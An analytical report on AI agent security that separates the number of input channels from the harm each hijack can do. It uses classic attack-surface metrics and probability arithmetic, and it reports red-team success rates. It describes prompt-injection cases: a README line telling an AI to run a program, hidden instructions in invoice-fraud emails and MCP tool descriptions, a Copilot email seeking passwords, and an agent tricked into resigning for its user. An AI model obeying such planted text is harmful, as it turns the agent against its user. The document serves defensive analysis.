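# Attack surface and consequence severity in AI agents: two separate effects of added capability

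## How agents are hijacked, and the two claims about added capability

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a web search or an email client, and uses the results to choose its next action. Companies use agents for work such as customer support and software development. Because an agent acts on what it reads, anyone who can give it text to read may be able to steer it. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page, or other content that the agent will read while working, and the agent follows them as if its user had typed them.

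Security researchers commonly warn that agents become riskier as developers give them more capabilities. This warning combines two claims. The first is that every new source of content gives attackers another route to the agent. The second is that every new permission increases the harm a successful attack does. The claims are easy to conflate because a single upgrade often has both effects, but they call for different remedies. An agent's owner should reduce what it reads if the risk comes mainly from the number of routes, or what it may do if the risk comes mainly from the harm per attack.

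### What turns a language model into an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It cannot open a file or send a message. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model writes a request for an action, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and so on until it reaches the goal or hits a limit.

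A tool is any function that the model can call in this way. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, divide tools into those that retrieve information, such as search or reading a file, and those that execute changes, such as sending an email or running a command. This matters for security because retrieval tools mostly bring outside content into the agent, while execution tools mostly let the agent change things outside itself.

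Every agent has short-term memory, which is the running conversation, including all earlier tool results. Developers add long-term memory by letting the agent store notes and look them up in later sessions. Willison suggests building this as another set of tools.

Autonomy depends on who decides the next step. *Building effective agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps beforehand. An agent may still stop at checkpoints for a person's approval, and it has more autonomy when there are fewer of them.

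### Instructions and data in one stream

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection. Until then, most researchers studying prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the chatbot's own user, typing hostile text into it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application fetches outside text, an attacker doesn't need access to the application. He can plant instructions on a page that search engines rank highly or in code that others import, or email them to the victim's assistant. Microsoft's Bing Chat could at the time read whatever page its user had open, and Greshake and colleagues found that invisible text on the page still affected the model.

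An attacker can hijack an agent in only a few steps. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant that has web access and can run commands on its user's computer. The user asks it to find a popular software project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README file that tells any AI reading it to download and run a certain program. The assistant needs the README to set up the project, so it fetches the file. The line enters the model's input along with everything else, and the model's next request is to run the attacker's program.

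*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model would obey a README by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, which includes both a recruiter's request to score a CV and any line in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate.

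Developers use markers to show which text came from the system's developer, which from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to rank these sources in that order. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the markers affect a model's internal representation of where text came from. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. The classifier gave text written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83 percent with the markers removed, and 85 percent when the researchers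 marked all of it as the user's words. Style therefore outweighed the markers, and an attacker can control the style of the text but not its markers. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier found the least role confusion to 70 percent where it found the most.

That is a finding about present models, and better training might improve on it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training cannot close the gap completely. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, the two being equally common. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

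P* = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. Only at TV = 1 does the error vanish. At the model's input the overlap is plain, because a word like "write" has the same representation in an order as in a document. For the later stages of processing, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not derive it, so the proof is weakest at the stage where a decision to call a tool takes shape. Even taken at full strength, the theorem rules out a guarantee of zero. It leaves open how small the error can become, and it does not cover designs in which software outside the model decides which actions to allow.

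### The confused deputy

The pattern is older than language models. Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so it gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

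A confused deputy, a term from the title of Hardy's paper, is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both its user and its owner, with no way to keep the two apart. He proposed making every request carry its own authority, so that users could give the compiler only files they had the right to write to.

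An agent reading a stranger's email is in the same position as the compiler, except that its instructions arrive in prose. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will find a complete fix for them like Hardy's. He therefore recommends that, for any tool a model can call, we assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to it.

### The two claims apart

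The first claim is that added capabilities open more input channels, the routes through which content that an attacker can influence reaches the agent. Together, these channels make up the agent's attack surface, though older usage in software security also includes potential damage in the term. Dehghantanha and Homayoun state the claim in its usual form, writing that agentic AI "vastly enlarges the attack surface."

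The second claim is that added capabilities raise consequence severity, the harm that one successful attack does. This would hold even if agents never gained new sources to read.

Kim and colleagues separate attack surface from severity more carefully than most. They describe an agent's design by seven features, and tie outside data sources, memory and the range of tools to the size of the attack surface. They tie the severity of the consequences to access to sensitive data, the power to act, and the user interface, since an interface that loads links automatically can leak data. They link the seventh feature, autonomy (how far the model directs its own workflow), to neither group, because it mainly affects how readily the model goes wrong once hostile text has arrived.

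Either effect can occur alone. For example, a program that summarizes news feeds for one reader might have no access to private data and output only plain text on a screen. If its owner adds ten more feeds, the attack surface grows a good deal, because ten more publishers, and anyone who can insert a sentence into their articles, can now get text to the model. But the worst result of a hijack is still a false or slanted summary.

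Suppose an agent reads a company's incoming invoices and enters them in a ledger, from which a clerk makes the payments. The company then lets the agent make the payments itself. The same suppliers still send the same documents to the same address, and attackers gain no new route to the agent. But a forged invoice that used to produce a bad ledger entry, which the clerk might have caught, can now send money out of the company's account. The same thing happened with Hardy's compiler. Users had always been able to type any file name, and Hardy traced the failure to when the company that ran the compiler added the permission.

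### Expected loss as a product of three factors

A piece of bookkeeping holds the two claims together:

expected loss = hostile inputs met × chance that each succeeds × loss per success.

If the second factor is successes divided by attempts, and the third is total loss divided by successes, the attempts and successes cancel, leaving the total loss. The equation is therefore true by definition, whether or not the factors are independent. Where channels differ, as strangers' emails and a colleague's shared files do, one can calculate the product for each channel and add the results.

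Risk analysts have long broken risk down in the same way. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for estimating losses from security failures, derives risk from the frequency of threat events, the probability that one causes a loss, and the size of that loss.

The first factor, exposure, is the number of hostile inputs the agent receives in a given period. The first claim bears on exposure only indirectly, because a new channel gives attackers an opportunity but adds nothing to exposure, and so nothing to expected loss, unless they use it. The FAIR standard accounts for this by splitting the frequency of threat events into how often an attacker is in a position to act and how likely the attacker is then to do so, given the expected gain, effort and risk.

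The second claim is about loss per success. The upper limit on this loss is the agent's blast radius, which is everything a hijacked agent can reach or change with its permissions.

Neither claim is about the middle factor, which depends on the attacker's skill and the model's resistance, meaning its tendency not to follow injected instructions. A developer can change this factor by swapping in a better model, without changing the agent's inputs or permissions. The factor also scales both effects. If it were zero, an agent could read the whole web and have full access to bank accounts with no risk from injection. Every added channel and every added permission would raise the risk substantially if the factor were one in two.

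Success needs to be defined carefully. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) assesses a personal agent that handles customer support email for a small booking business. In one scenario, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. *MATRA* treats the theft as two steps that must both work, manipulating the model and getting the data out. When the agent is restricted in whom it may email and what links its replies may contain, *MATRA* rates the theft as less likely but leaves its impact at "high." One could equally say that the hijack succeeds as often as before but causes less loss. The product is the same as long as the restriction is counted only once, but the choice determines which claim the result supports. It is clearer to count a success once the agent acts on the injected instruction, and to put whatever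 its permissions then allow or prevent under loss, so that the middle factor measures little besides resistance.

### An email assistant that gains powers

Suppose the owner of a small firm has an AI assistant that reads her incoming mail, summarizes it and drafts replies, which she checks and sends herself. Strangers can reach the assistant only through her inbox. A stranger who hijacks it can use it to mislead her in a summary or slip something into a draft, and she may not notice.

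She first gives the assistant web search. Every page it opens is now an input channel, and most of those pages belong to strangers. Its power to do harm increases only slightly, because a hijacked assistant could now leak a line from her mail by including it in a web address it requests.

Lasting memory is harder to classify. The assistant reads its saved notes in later sessions, so an attacker who gets one instruction into them can keep influencing it even after his email is deleted. Greshake and colleagues predicted this in 2023. Memory therefore counts as an added input, but it also increases severity because a single successful attack can do harm over many sessions.

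Last, she lets it pay invoices. No new sender can reach it, and any success may now cost her money.

Attackers already write to assistants like hers. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails meant to manipulate both the human recipient and any AI assistant reading them. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that another security company, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, asked for about $88,000, and offered a discount that would soon expire. They also contained an instruction for AI agents, written in white text one pixel high and in special characters that a person would not see. Such sightings are evidence that agents are exposed to these attacks, but they don't show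 how often agents comply. At worst, such an email could have made the first version of the assistant produce a misleading summary, and its owner would still have had to decide whether to pay. The version that pays invoices could send the money itself.

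## How software security has measured entry points and damage

When security engineers began to measure attack surface in 2003, they wanted a single number for how open a program was to attack. That number combined the ways into the program with the damage an attacker could do once inside. Later scoring systems, including one for AI agents, also produce a single number, though some keep the two parts separate until the last step.

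### Howard's score for Windows

Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, wanted to know whether a product's next version was more secure than the one on sale. Known bugs were a poor guide, because attackers would later find others. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (2003), he proposed counting the features that attackers usually target, whether or not they contain a flaw. He compared these features to banks, which will always attract robbers even if a particular bank is secure.

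He used past vulnerabilities to list 17 such features of Windows, which he and others called attack vectors. They included open network sockets, background services, an enabled guest account, and files that anyone can change. He weighted each one from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one and added up the weights for seven configurations of Windows.

| Version of Windows | Default score | Score after one change |
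|---|---|---|
| NT 4 | 316.9 | 597.9 (Option Pack added) |
| 2000 | 348.9 | none given |
| XP | 189.5 | 124.4 (firewall turned on) |
| Server 2003 | 173.9 | 188.8 (web server added) |

The Option Pack installed Microsoft's web server on NT 4 and nearly doubled the operating system's score. On Server 2003, a redesigned web server added only 15 points.

Later that year, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three vectors for scripting features, bringing the list to 20, and recalculated the scores for five configurations. They also published the weights. A background service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. Moving a service that doesn't run by default from an ordinary account to an administrator account therefore raises its contribution from 0.4 to 1.3, although the move creates no new way to reach it. Howard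 had argued for weighting privilege because attackers are more likely to probe a privileged service and because, if its code is flawed, "the resulting damage could be disastrous."

The scores matched what users had seen. The Code Red and Nimda worms were a far greater threat to NT 4 machines with the web server than to those without it. Following Microsoft's security checklist cut the score of NT 4 with the web server from 598.3 to 395.4, and Code Red did not affect machines set up this way. This match is only modest support for the scores, because Howard had chosen the features by studying past attacks.

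Howard and colleagues advised against relying on the total. A system with many open sockets and no weak accounts can have the same total as one with many weak accounts and no open sockets, even though the two are vulnerable to different attacks. They preferred to compare systems one vector at a time.

Howard's later article *Attack Surface* made limiting the damage from exploited code an explicit goal of attack surface reduction, alongside running less code by default and letting fewer untrusted users reach that code. His example was a flaw in Crystal Reports, a reporting program, that let attackers read and delete files through its web viewer. Where the viewer ran under Microsoft's default low-privilege account, they could read files but not delete them. Howard counted this as reducing the attack surface, even though attackers could still exploit the flaw.

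### Entry points, exit points and stored data

Howard's method needed an expert to choose the features and weights. When the computer scientists Manadhata and Wing tried it on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to set the weights, so they gave every attack vector the same one. Their 2011 paper, *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, replaced the expert's list with a definition that applies to any program.

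They began with the program's methods, named blocks of code that each do one job. A method that receives data from outside the program is an entry point, and one that sends data out is an exit point. Either can be direct or indirect. On a web server, for example, the method that receives a visitor's login details is a direct entry point. If it passes them to another method that checks the password, the second method is an indirect entry point.

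The attack surface has two further parts. Channels are the connections through which outsiders reach the program, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are stored things, such as files and cookies, that both the program and an attacker can use. An attacker can write to a file today and wait for the program to read it tomorrow. The attack surface is then a triple,

⟨M, C, I⟩,

where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels, and I the set of untrusted data items.

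The definition carries over to agents quite well. A tool that fetches web pages is an entry point, and an agent's saved notes are untrusted data items if a stranger can get text into them. A tool that sends email is an exit point, so an agent that gains only the power to send email has a larger attack surface under this definition. If attack surface meant input channels alone, the agent's attack surface would stay the same and its capacity for harm would grow. Manadhata and Wing had a good reason to include exit points, because some attacks work by receiving data from a program. For an agent, however, including them counts part of the damage as attack surface before anyone has assigned a weight.

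### What the theorem proves

Manadhata and Wing modeled a program as an input/output automaton, a machine that moves between states by taking input, output or internal actions. The program's environment consists of an attacker, a shared data store and other systems. A schedule is a sequence of actions that the program and its environment can perform together, and a potential attack is any schedule that includes at least one of the program's input or output actions.

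Suppose system A has everything in system B's attack surface and at least one thing more, and the two are otherwise the same. Theorem 1.1 states that

attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B),

which means that every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one that B lacks.

To prove this, suppose A's only addition is a direct entry point, m. A can still do everything B can, so every schedule that counts as an attack on B is also available against A. Since m is an entry point, something in the environment can send it data, so at least one schedule must contain m. That schedule is impossible on B, which lacks m. If the addition is an indirect entry point, the same reasoning applies to a schedule in which a direct entry point passes data to it. If the addition is a channel, some entry or exit point must depend on it under the model, so A must also have a method that B lacks,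 and the first argument applies.

The theorem compares opportunities for attack. Under this definition, even an ordinary visitor logging in is a potential attack, because the schedule contains an input action. The theorem does not include probabilities or the attacker's skill, so it does not show that more attacks on A will succeed. It also does not show that A has more flaws, and Manadhata and Wing say that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. If the code behind m has no flaws, the additional schedules do no harm.

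For an agent, then, the theorem supports a weak version of the claim about inputs. If the owner adds a news feed, hostile text can reach the model through more possible sequences of events. The theorem does not establish whether anyone will write such text or whether the model will obey it.

### Weighing each entry point by damage

A plain count treats a harmless entry point and a dangerous one alike. Manadhata and Wing therefore weighted each item in the attack surface by its damage potential-effort ratio:

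contribution = damage potential ÷ effort.

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first obtain. The attack surface measure sums the ratios of damage potential to effort, with separate totals for methods, channels and data items.

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) compares two mail servers by assigning numbers to damage potential and attacker effort. It sets damage potential at 5 for root privilege, which means full control of a Unix machine, and at 3 for the privilege of a logged-in user. It sets effort at 3 for a method that an attacker can reach only after logging in, and at 1 for a method open to anyone.

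| Server | Entry points | Sum of ratios |
|---|---|---|
| A | Five with user privilege, behind a login | 5 × 3/3 = 5 |
| B | One with user privilege, behind a login; one with root privilege, open to anyone | 3/3 + 5/1 = 6 |
| B with root privilege removed | One with user privilege, behind a login; one with user privilege, open to anyone | 3/3 + 3/1 = 4 |

Server B has three fewer entry points than server A but a larger measured attack surface. Its owner can bring its score below A's by lowering one method's privilege, without closing either entry point or making it harder to reach. The measure therefore already includes severity, so an increase in a program's measured attack surface after an upgrade doesn't by itself show whether attackers gained a new route or more power over an old one.

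The weight given to damage can decide which of two programs ranks as more secure. Manadhata and colleagues compared ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two file-transfer servers with similar numbers of entry and exit points, and varied their assumptions about relative harm and effort by changing the numerical gaps between successive levels of privilege and of access rights. With a gap of 2 for privilege and 17 for access, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. When the privilege levels were close together, Wu-FTPD scored higher because it had more entry and exit points. When they were far apart, ProFTPD scored higher because many of its methods ran under a special account with access to every file on the server.

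Manadhata and Wing related their measure to the standard formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of each event by its consequence and adds the results. The ratio represents the consequence, and the probability is the chance that the code has an exploitable flaw. Since nobody can reliably predict undiscovered flaws, they set that probability to 1 for every item. This is a cautious choice for a developer deciding what to switch off, but it leaves out the chance that an attack succeeds, which for an agent depends partly on how well the model resists injected instructions.

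They also described a case in which their measure goes wrong. Suppose one system has 1,000 entry points with a ratio of 1 each, and another has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first scores higher, though most people would consider it safer. They replied that the measure is meant for similar systems with comparable ratios, where such extremes should not arise. That is reasonable for two mail servers but less reassuring for an agent before and after its owner lets it make payments, since the payment tool may outweigh all its other tools.

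Some evidence suggests that the combined score tracks security. Manadhata and Wing found that most security patches they examined in open-source programs such as Firefox lowered the program's score. They also cited reports that the Sasser, Zotob and Nachi worms did not affect some versions of Windows because Microsoft had reduced those versions' attack surfaces. Neither finding shows how much of the benefit came from fewer entry points and how much from lower privileges.

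Other researchers have used "attack surface" more loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review, found that some papers did not define the term and expected readers to understand it intuitively. A warning that agents have a larger attack surface may therefore refer to more entry points, greater potential damage, or both.

### Scores that begin with separate parts

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's usual way of rating a known flaw, starts with separate ratings for how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it can cause. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* describes these two groups of ratings in version 4.0. Exploitability includes whether the attacker needs privileges or must get a user to do something. Impact covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in others connected to it.

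An older version, 3.1, shows most simply how the parts come together. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US standards agency, the base score for a flaw whose effects stay within one system is

base score = min(impact + exploitability, 10), rounded up,

unless the impact is zero, in which case the score is zero too. If the effects spread beyond that system, the sum is first multiplied by 1.08. A flaw with 3.9 for exploitability and 3.6 for impact scores 7.5, as does one with 1.6 and 5.9. The total hides the difference between an easy attack that does moderate damage and a difficult one that does more. But an analyst who has the sub-scores can still see it, which is impossible with Howard's total.

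NIST (2022) tested the CVSS version 3 equation against the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS, because the specification did not justify some features of the equation's design.

CVSS also uses the word "severity" differently from most discussions of agents. According to Rapid7's (2023) summary of version 4.0, the base score measures the severity of a vulnerability and is not a measure of risk on its own. That severity includes exploitability, or how hard a single flaw is to use, so it is broader than the harm done by one successful attack. Exploitability does not measure how many other routes into the system exist, so the CVSS sub-scores do not correspond neatly to the two claims about agents.

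OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is adapting CVSS to agents as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with an Agentic AI Risk Score, a multiplier for the level of threat, and a factor for any mitigations. OWASP bases the agentic score on ten "risk amplification factors." According to Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, AIVSS measures the amplifying effect of autonomy and memory, among other things.

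AIVSS therefore separates the original flaw from the danger added when an agent acts on it, but it does not separate entry points from damage. Its base score already combines exploitability with impact, and some of the agentic factors affect both. Memory is the clearest case. It adds an input and raises severity, so a high rating for it could reflect either effect. To separate the two effects, an assessor would have to rate each factor twice, once for the access it gives attackers and once for the harm it allows.

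### The problem of security software

A smaller attack surface does not always make a system more secure. Antivirus software reads untrusted files and often runs with high privileges, so uninstalling it shrinks the attack surface but may well leave the machine less secure. Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014) made this point about security mechanisms built into operating systems in *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others*, and Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) repeated it for security software that a user might uninstall in *A Survey on Security Metrics*.

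Some security features do reduce the measure. Turning on the firewall lowered Windows XP's score from 189.5 to 124.4 in Howard's table, because a firewall closes routes into the system. The objection applies to protective software that must itself read hostile input. Theorem 1.1 holds even in that case, but only because it compares systems that are identical apart from the added item, so every old attack must remain possible. Antivirus software that blocks some old attacks does not meet that condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

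Nayak and colleagues responded to the problem by measuring what attackers do. They defined a machine's exercised attack surface as the number of distinct vulnerabilities that attackers try to exploit on it in a given month, and calculated it from nearly 300 million reports of attacks that Symantec's security software had blocked on more than six million machines over four years. Attackers had used only 15 percent of the publicly known vulnerabilities across Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader. Nayak and colleagues estimated that more than 93 percent of Windows users would go four years without an attack on Windows itself, but that only half of Adobe Reader users would go that long without an attack on Reader.

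The entry points that attackers use thus differ sharply from those that exist, and a count of possible entry points would miss this. But the newer measure is based on past attacks, and Pendleton and colleagues note that attackers may later turn to a part of the attack surface they have so far ignored. Howard argued for switching off unused features because of that possibility, since a feature that isn't running cannot be attacked through a flaw discovered later.

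Field data do not easily separate the two effects either. *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* (Dumitraș, 2014) reported that attackers exploited a notably smaller share of known vulnerabilities after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10. Both releases introduced a sandbox, which confines malicious code to limit the damage it can do. Internet Explorer 7 also dropped several old features to reduce its attack surface. Because the changes arrived together, Dumitraș could not tell how much each had contributed.

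The same difficulty arises with agents when a developer adds a second model to screen incoming email for injected instructions. The screening model reads hostile text, so it is a new entry point, and an attacker may try to fool it. But if it catches most attacks, the agent may be much safer overall, even though the count of entry points has gone up.

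## The case that added inputs drive the risk

One view is that more capable agents are riskier mainly because they take in more inputs. Developers add most capabilities to make an agent more useful, which often means giving it more to read, and strangers can write some of that material.

An injection cannot succeed until hostile text reaches the model. An attacker needs only one unprotected channel to deliver that text, so a developer must protect them all. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation can direct the same agent, with the same permissions, as one in an email. The developer also cannot count on the model to refuse. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that operators "must assume that any malicious instruction reaching the model may be followed." Lynch and Harang (2025) make the same point in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk on NVIDIA's attempts to break into agents: "If the LLM can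 see it, the attacker can use it."

Companies that sell browser agents say the agents are exposed to a very wide range of inputs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) refers to "an effectively unbounded surface area" that includes emails, shared documents, forums and any web page. Anthropic calls the attack surface of browser agents "vast," since every advertisement or script on a page could carry an attack. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's browser agent, makes the same point about anything a browser can display. But OpenAI and Anthropic also list the agent's range of actions as a separate danger, so their statements support the premise that inputs multiply but not the conclusion that inputs matter more than the actions an agent can take.

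*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that autonomy "enlarges the attack surface," using the term only for input channels. But the studies it cites there found that a model becomes easier to manipulate once it has tools and memory, because its safety training carries over poorly. This loss of resistance would make every existing channel more dangerous even if the agent gained no new ones.

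### How each capability adds channels

Tools that fetch content add the most obvious channels. In one of Lynch and Harang's demonstrations, the attacker posts an issue, or problem report, containing instructions on a public software project. When a developer later asks a coding agent to help resolve the project's open issues, the agent reads those instructions along with the genuine reports. Instructions can also be placed in images. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) includes attacks in which the agent extracts words from an image and may then follow them.

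Tool descriptions are also an input to the model. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and describes each one in ordinary language, and the model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use. Whoever writes a description can therefore get text to the model before the agent calls the tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports small experiments, with ten runs per attack, in which some descriptions claimed that their tool was the best option and others were meant to change how the agent used harmless tools. Both methods worked more than 70 percent of the time.

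An attacker must first get his server installed, but this may not be hard. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 percent told users to run code directly from GitHub without checking its integrity. They also identified a less obvious channel, in which MCP lets a server send its own prompts to the agent's model and label them as the user's words. None of the three applications they examined showed users which prompts came from the server.

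Coding agents also read files of standing instructions stored with a project. Lynch and Harang altered one of these files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They hid a command in characters that the editor doesn't display, so a person opening the file saw only a request to write secure code.

Retrieval gives the agent access to a company's stored documents. When a user asks a question, software searches the collection for passages with similar meanings and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who gets one document into the collection can therefore have it reach the model when a user asks a related question. Lynch and Harang describe an email in a mailbox that Microsoft's Copilot assistant can search. The email contains instructions to respond to any question about payroll by asking for the user's password, and then to send the password to the attacker's site. The victim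 doesn't need to open the email, because a question about payroll is enough to retrieve it.

Outsiders usually cannot write to an agent's memory directly, so they have to get the agent to do it through a page or message that it summarizes in its notes. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, separates the moment when hostile content enters from the moment when it takes effect. An instruction might enter during a web search and take effect weeks later, in a task that involves no outside content.

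In systems of several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an agent without web access can still receive an attacker's text through another agent that has it. Shahriar and colleagues found that benchmarks cover user queries and tool responses heavily but have largely neglected messages between agents, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Lynch and Harang's diagram of a typical agent lists conversation history, long-term memory and delegation to other agents as both inputs and outputs. A hijacked agent can use any of these to pass on text that later hijacks it again.

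The longer an agent runs unattended, the more content it reads that the user never asked it to consult. OpenAI trained a model to search for attacks on its own browser agent. One attack it found began with an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the task and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI therefore advises users against broad requests such as reviewing all their mail and taking "whatever action is needed."

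A long run also gives an attack that fails at first more time to succeed. In another of Lynch and Harang's examples, an agent tried to install a hostile software package and got an error because the address was misspelled. It then worked out the correct spelling and tried again.

### The chance of at least one success

The view that inputs drive the risk gets much of its force from arithmetic. Suppose that each hostile input has the same chance, p, of hijacking the agent, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

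P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The middle two values of p come from a public contest in attacking agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They are only illustrations, because an agent in use will face different attackers and tasks. Under the formula, a model that resists 199 out of 200 attacks still has a 39 percent chance of falling to at least one of a hundred attacks.

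When p is very small, P is close to n × p, so the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, as the top row shows. A developer who doubles the number of hostile inputs must then halve p to keep the risk about the same. After n attempts, the next one raises P by p(1 − p)ⁿ, so extra attempts add little when p is close to 1. If p is 90 percent, the second attempt adds nine percentage points and the third adds less than one.

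Added inputs therefore make the largest proportional difference to agents that already resist most attacks, because an attacker who can hijack an agent nine times out of ten gains little from a second channel.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The formula requires independent attempts, but an agent's channels are not independent because they all lead to the same model. If the model ignores a trick in an email, it will probably ignore the same trick on a web page. For this reason, Truong-Le and colleagues counted hostile instructions in web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs as a single attack if they all exploited the same confusion of instructions with data.

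In the extreme case, an attacker sends the same text through 100 channels to a model that always reacts to it in the same way. Either every attempt works or none does, so the chance of at least one success is p, just as it would be for one attempt. Most real cases lie somewhere between one chance and n independent ones. The effective number of independent chances, m, is the number that makes the formula match the observed P:

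m = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − p).

However the attempts are related, P is at least the chance that the most promising attempt succeeds and at most the sum of all the attempts' chances. For 100 attempts at 0.5 percent each, P is between 0.5 and 50 percent. The 39 percent figure, which assumes the attempts are independent, is near the top of that range.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that show how far real attempts are from being independent. A single attack on Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded about 38 percent of the time. The 15 attempts were about as effective as seven independent ones.

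In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts worked, or 0.54 percent. If every attempt had had the same chance of working, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. Instead, all the successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5 percent of attempts worked, so the average describes none of the 14 well.

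Anthropic's September 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, contains a similar result for coding. The attacker succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts overall but failed in all 200 attempts in nine of the 40 scenarios. These tests repeated attacks within fixed scenarios and did not add channels to an agent, so they cannot be used to estimate m for an agent that gains a mailbox. They suggest, however, that the circumstances of an attack can matter more than the number of tries.

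Dependence between attempts bunches the successes together but doesn't lower their expected number, which is still n × p. For an agent that pays invoices, where each success may cost money, the expected loss therefore stays the same, provided the loss per success doesn't change. If an agent is guarding one secret, the first success does most of the damage, so P, the probability of at least one success, is a better measure of the risk.

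Successful attacks can also bunch across users. As Anthropic points out in the September card, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it. If those agents share a model, their risks are not independent, and a good attack may work on a large share of them at once.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every channel. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 750 tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, with attacks through five parts of the system. In shopping tasks, hostile text in the agent's surroundings, such as product descriptions, made Gemini 3 Flash break a safety rule 14 percent of the time. When the attacker could falsify tool results or alter the agent's governing instructions, the rate was above 80 percent.

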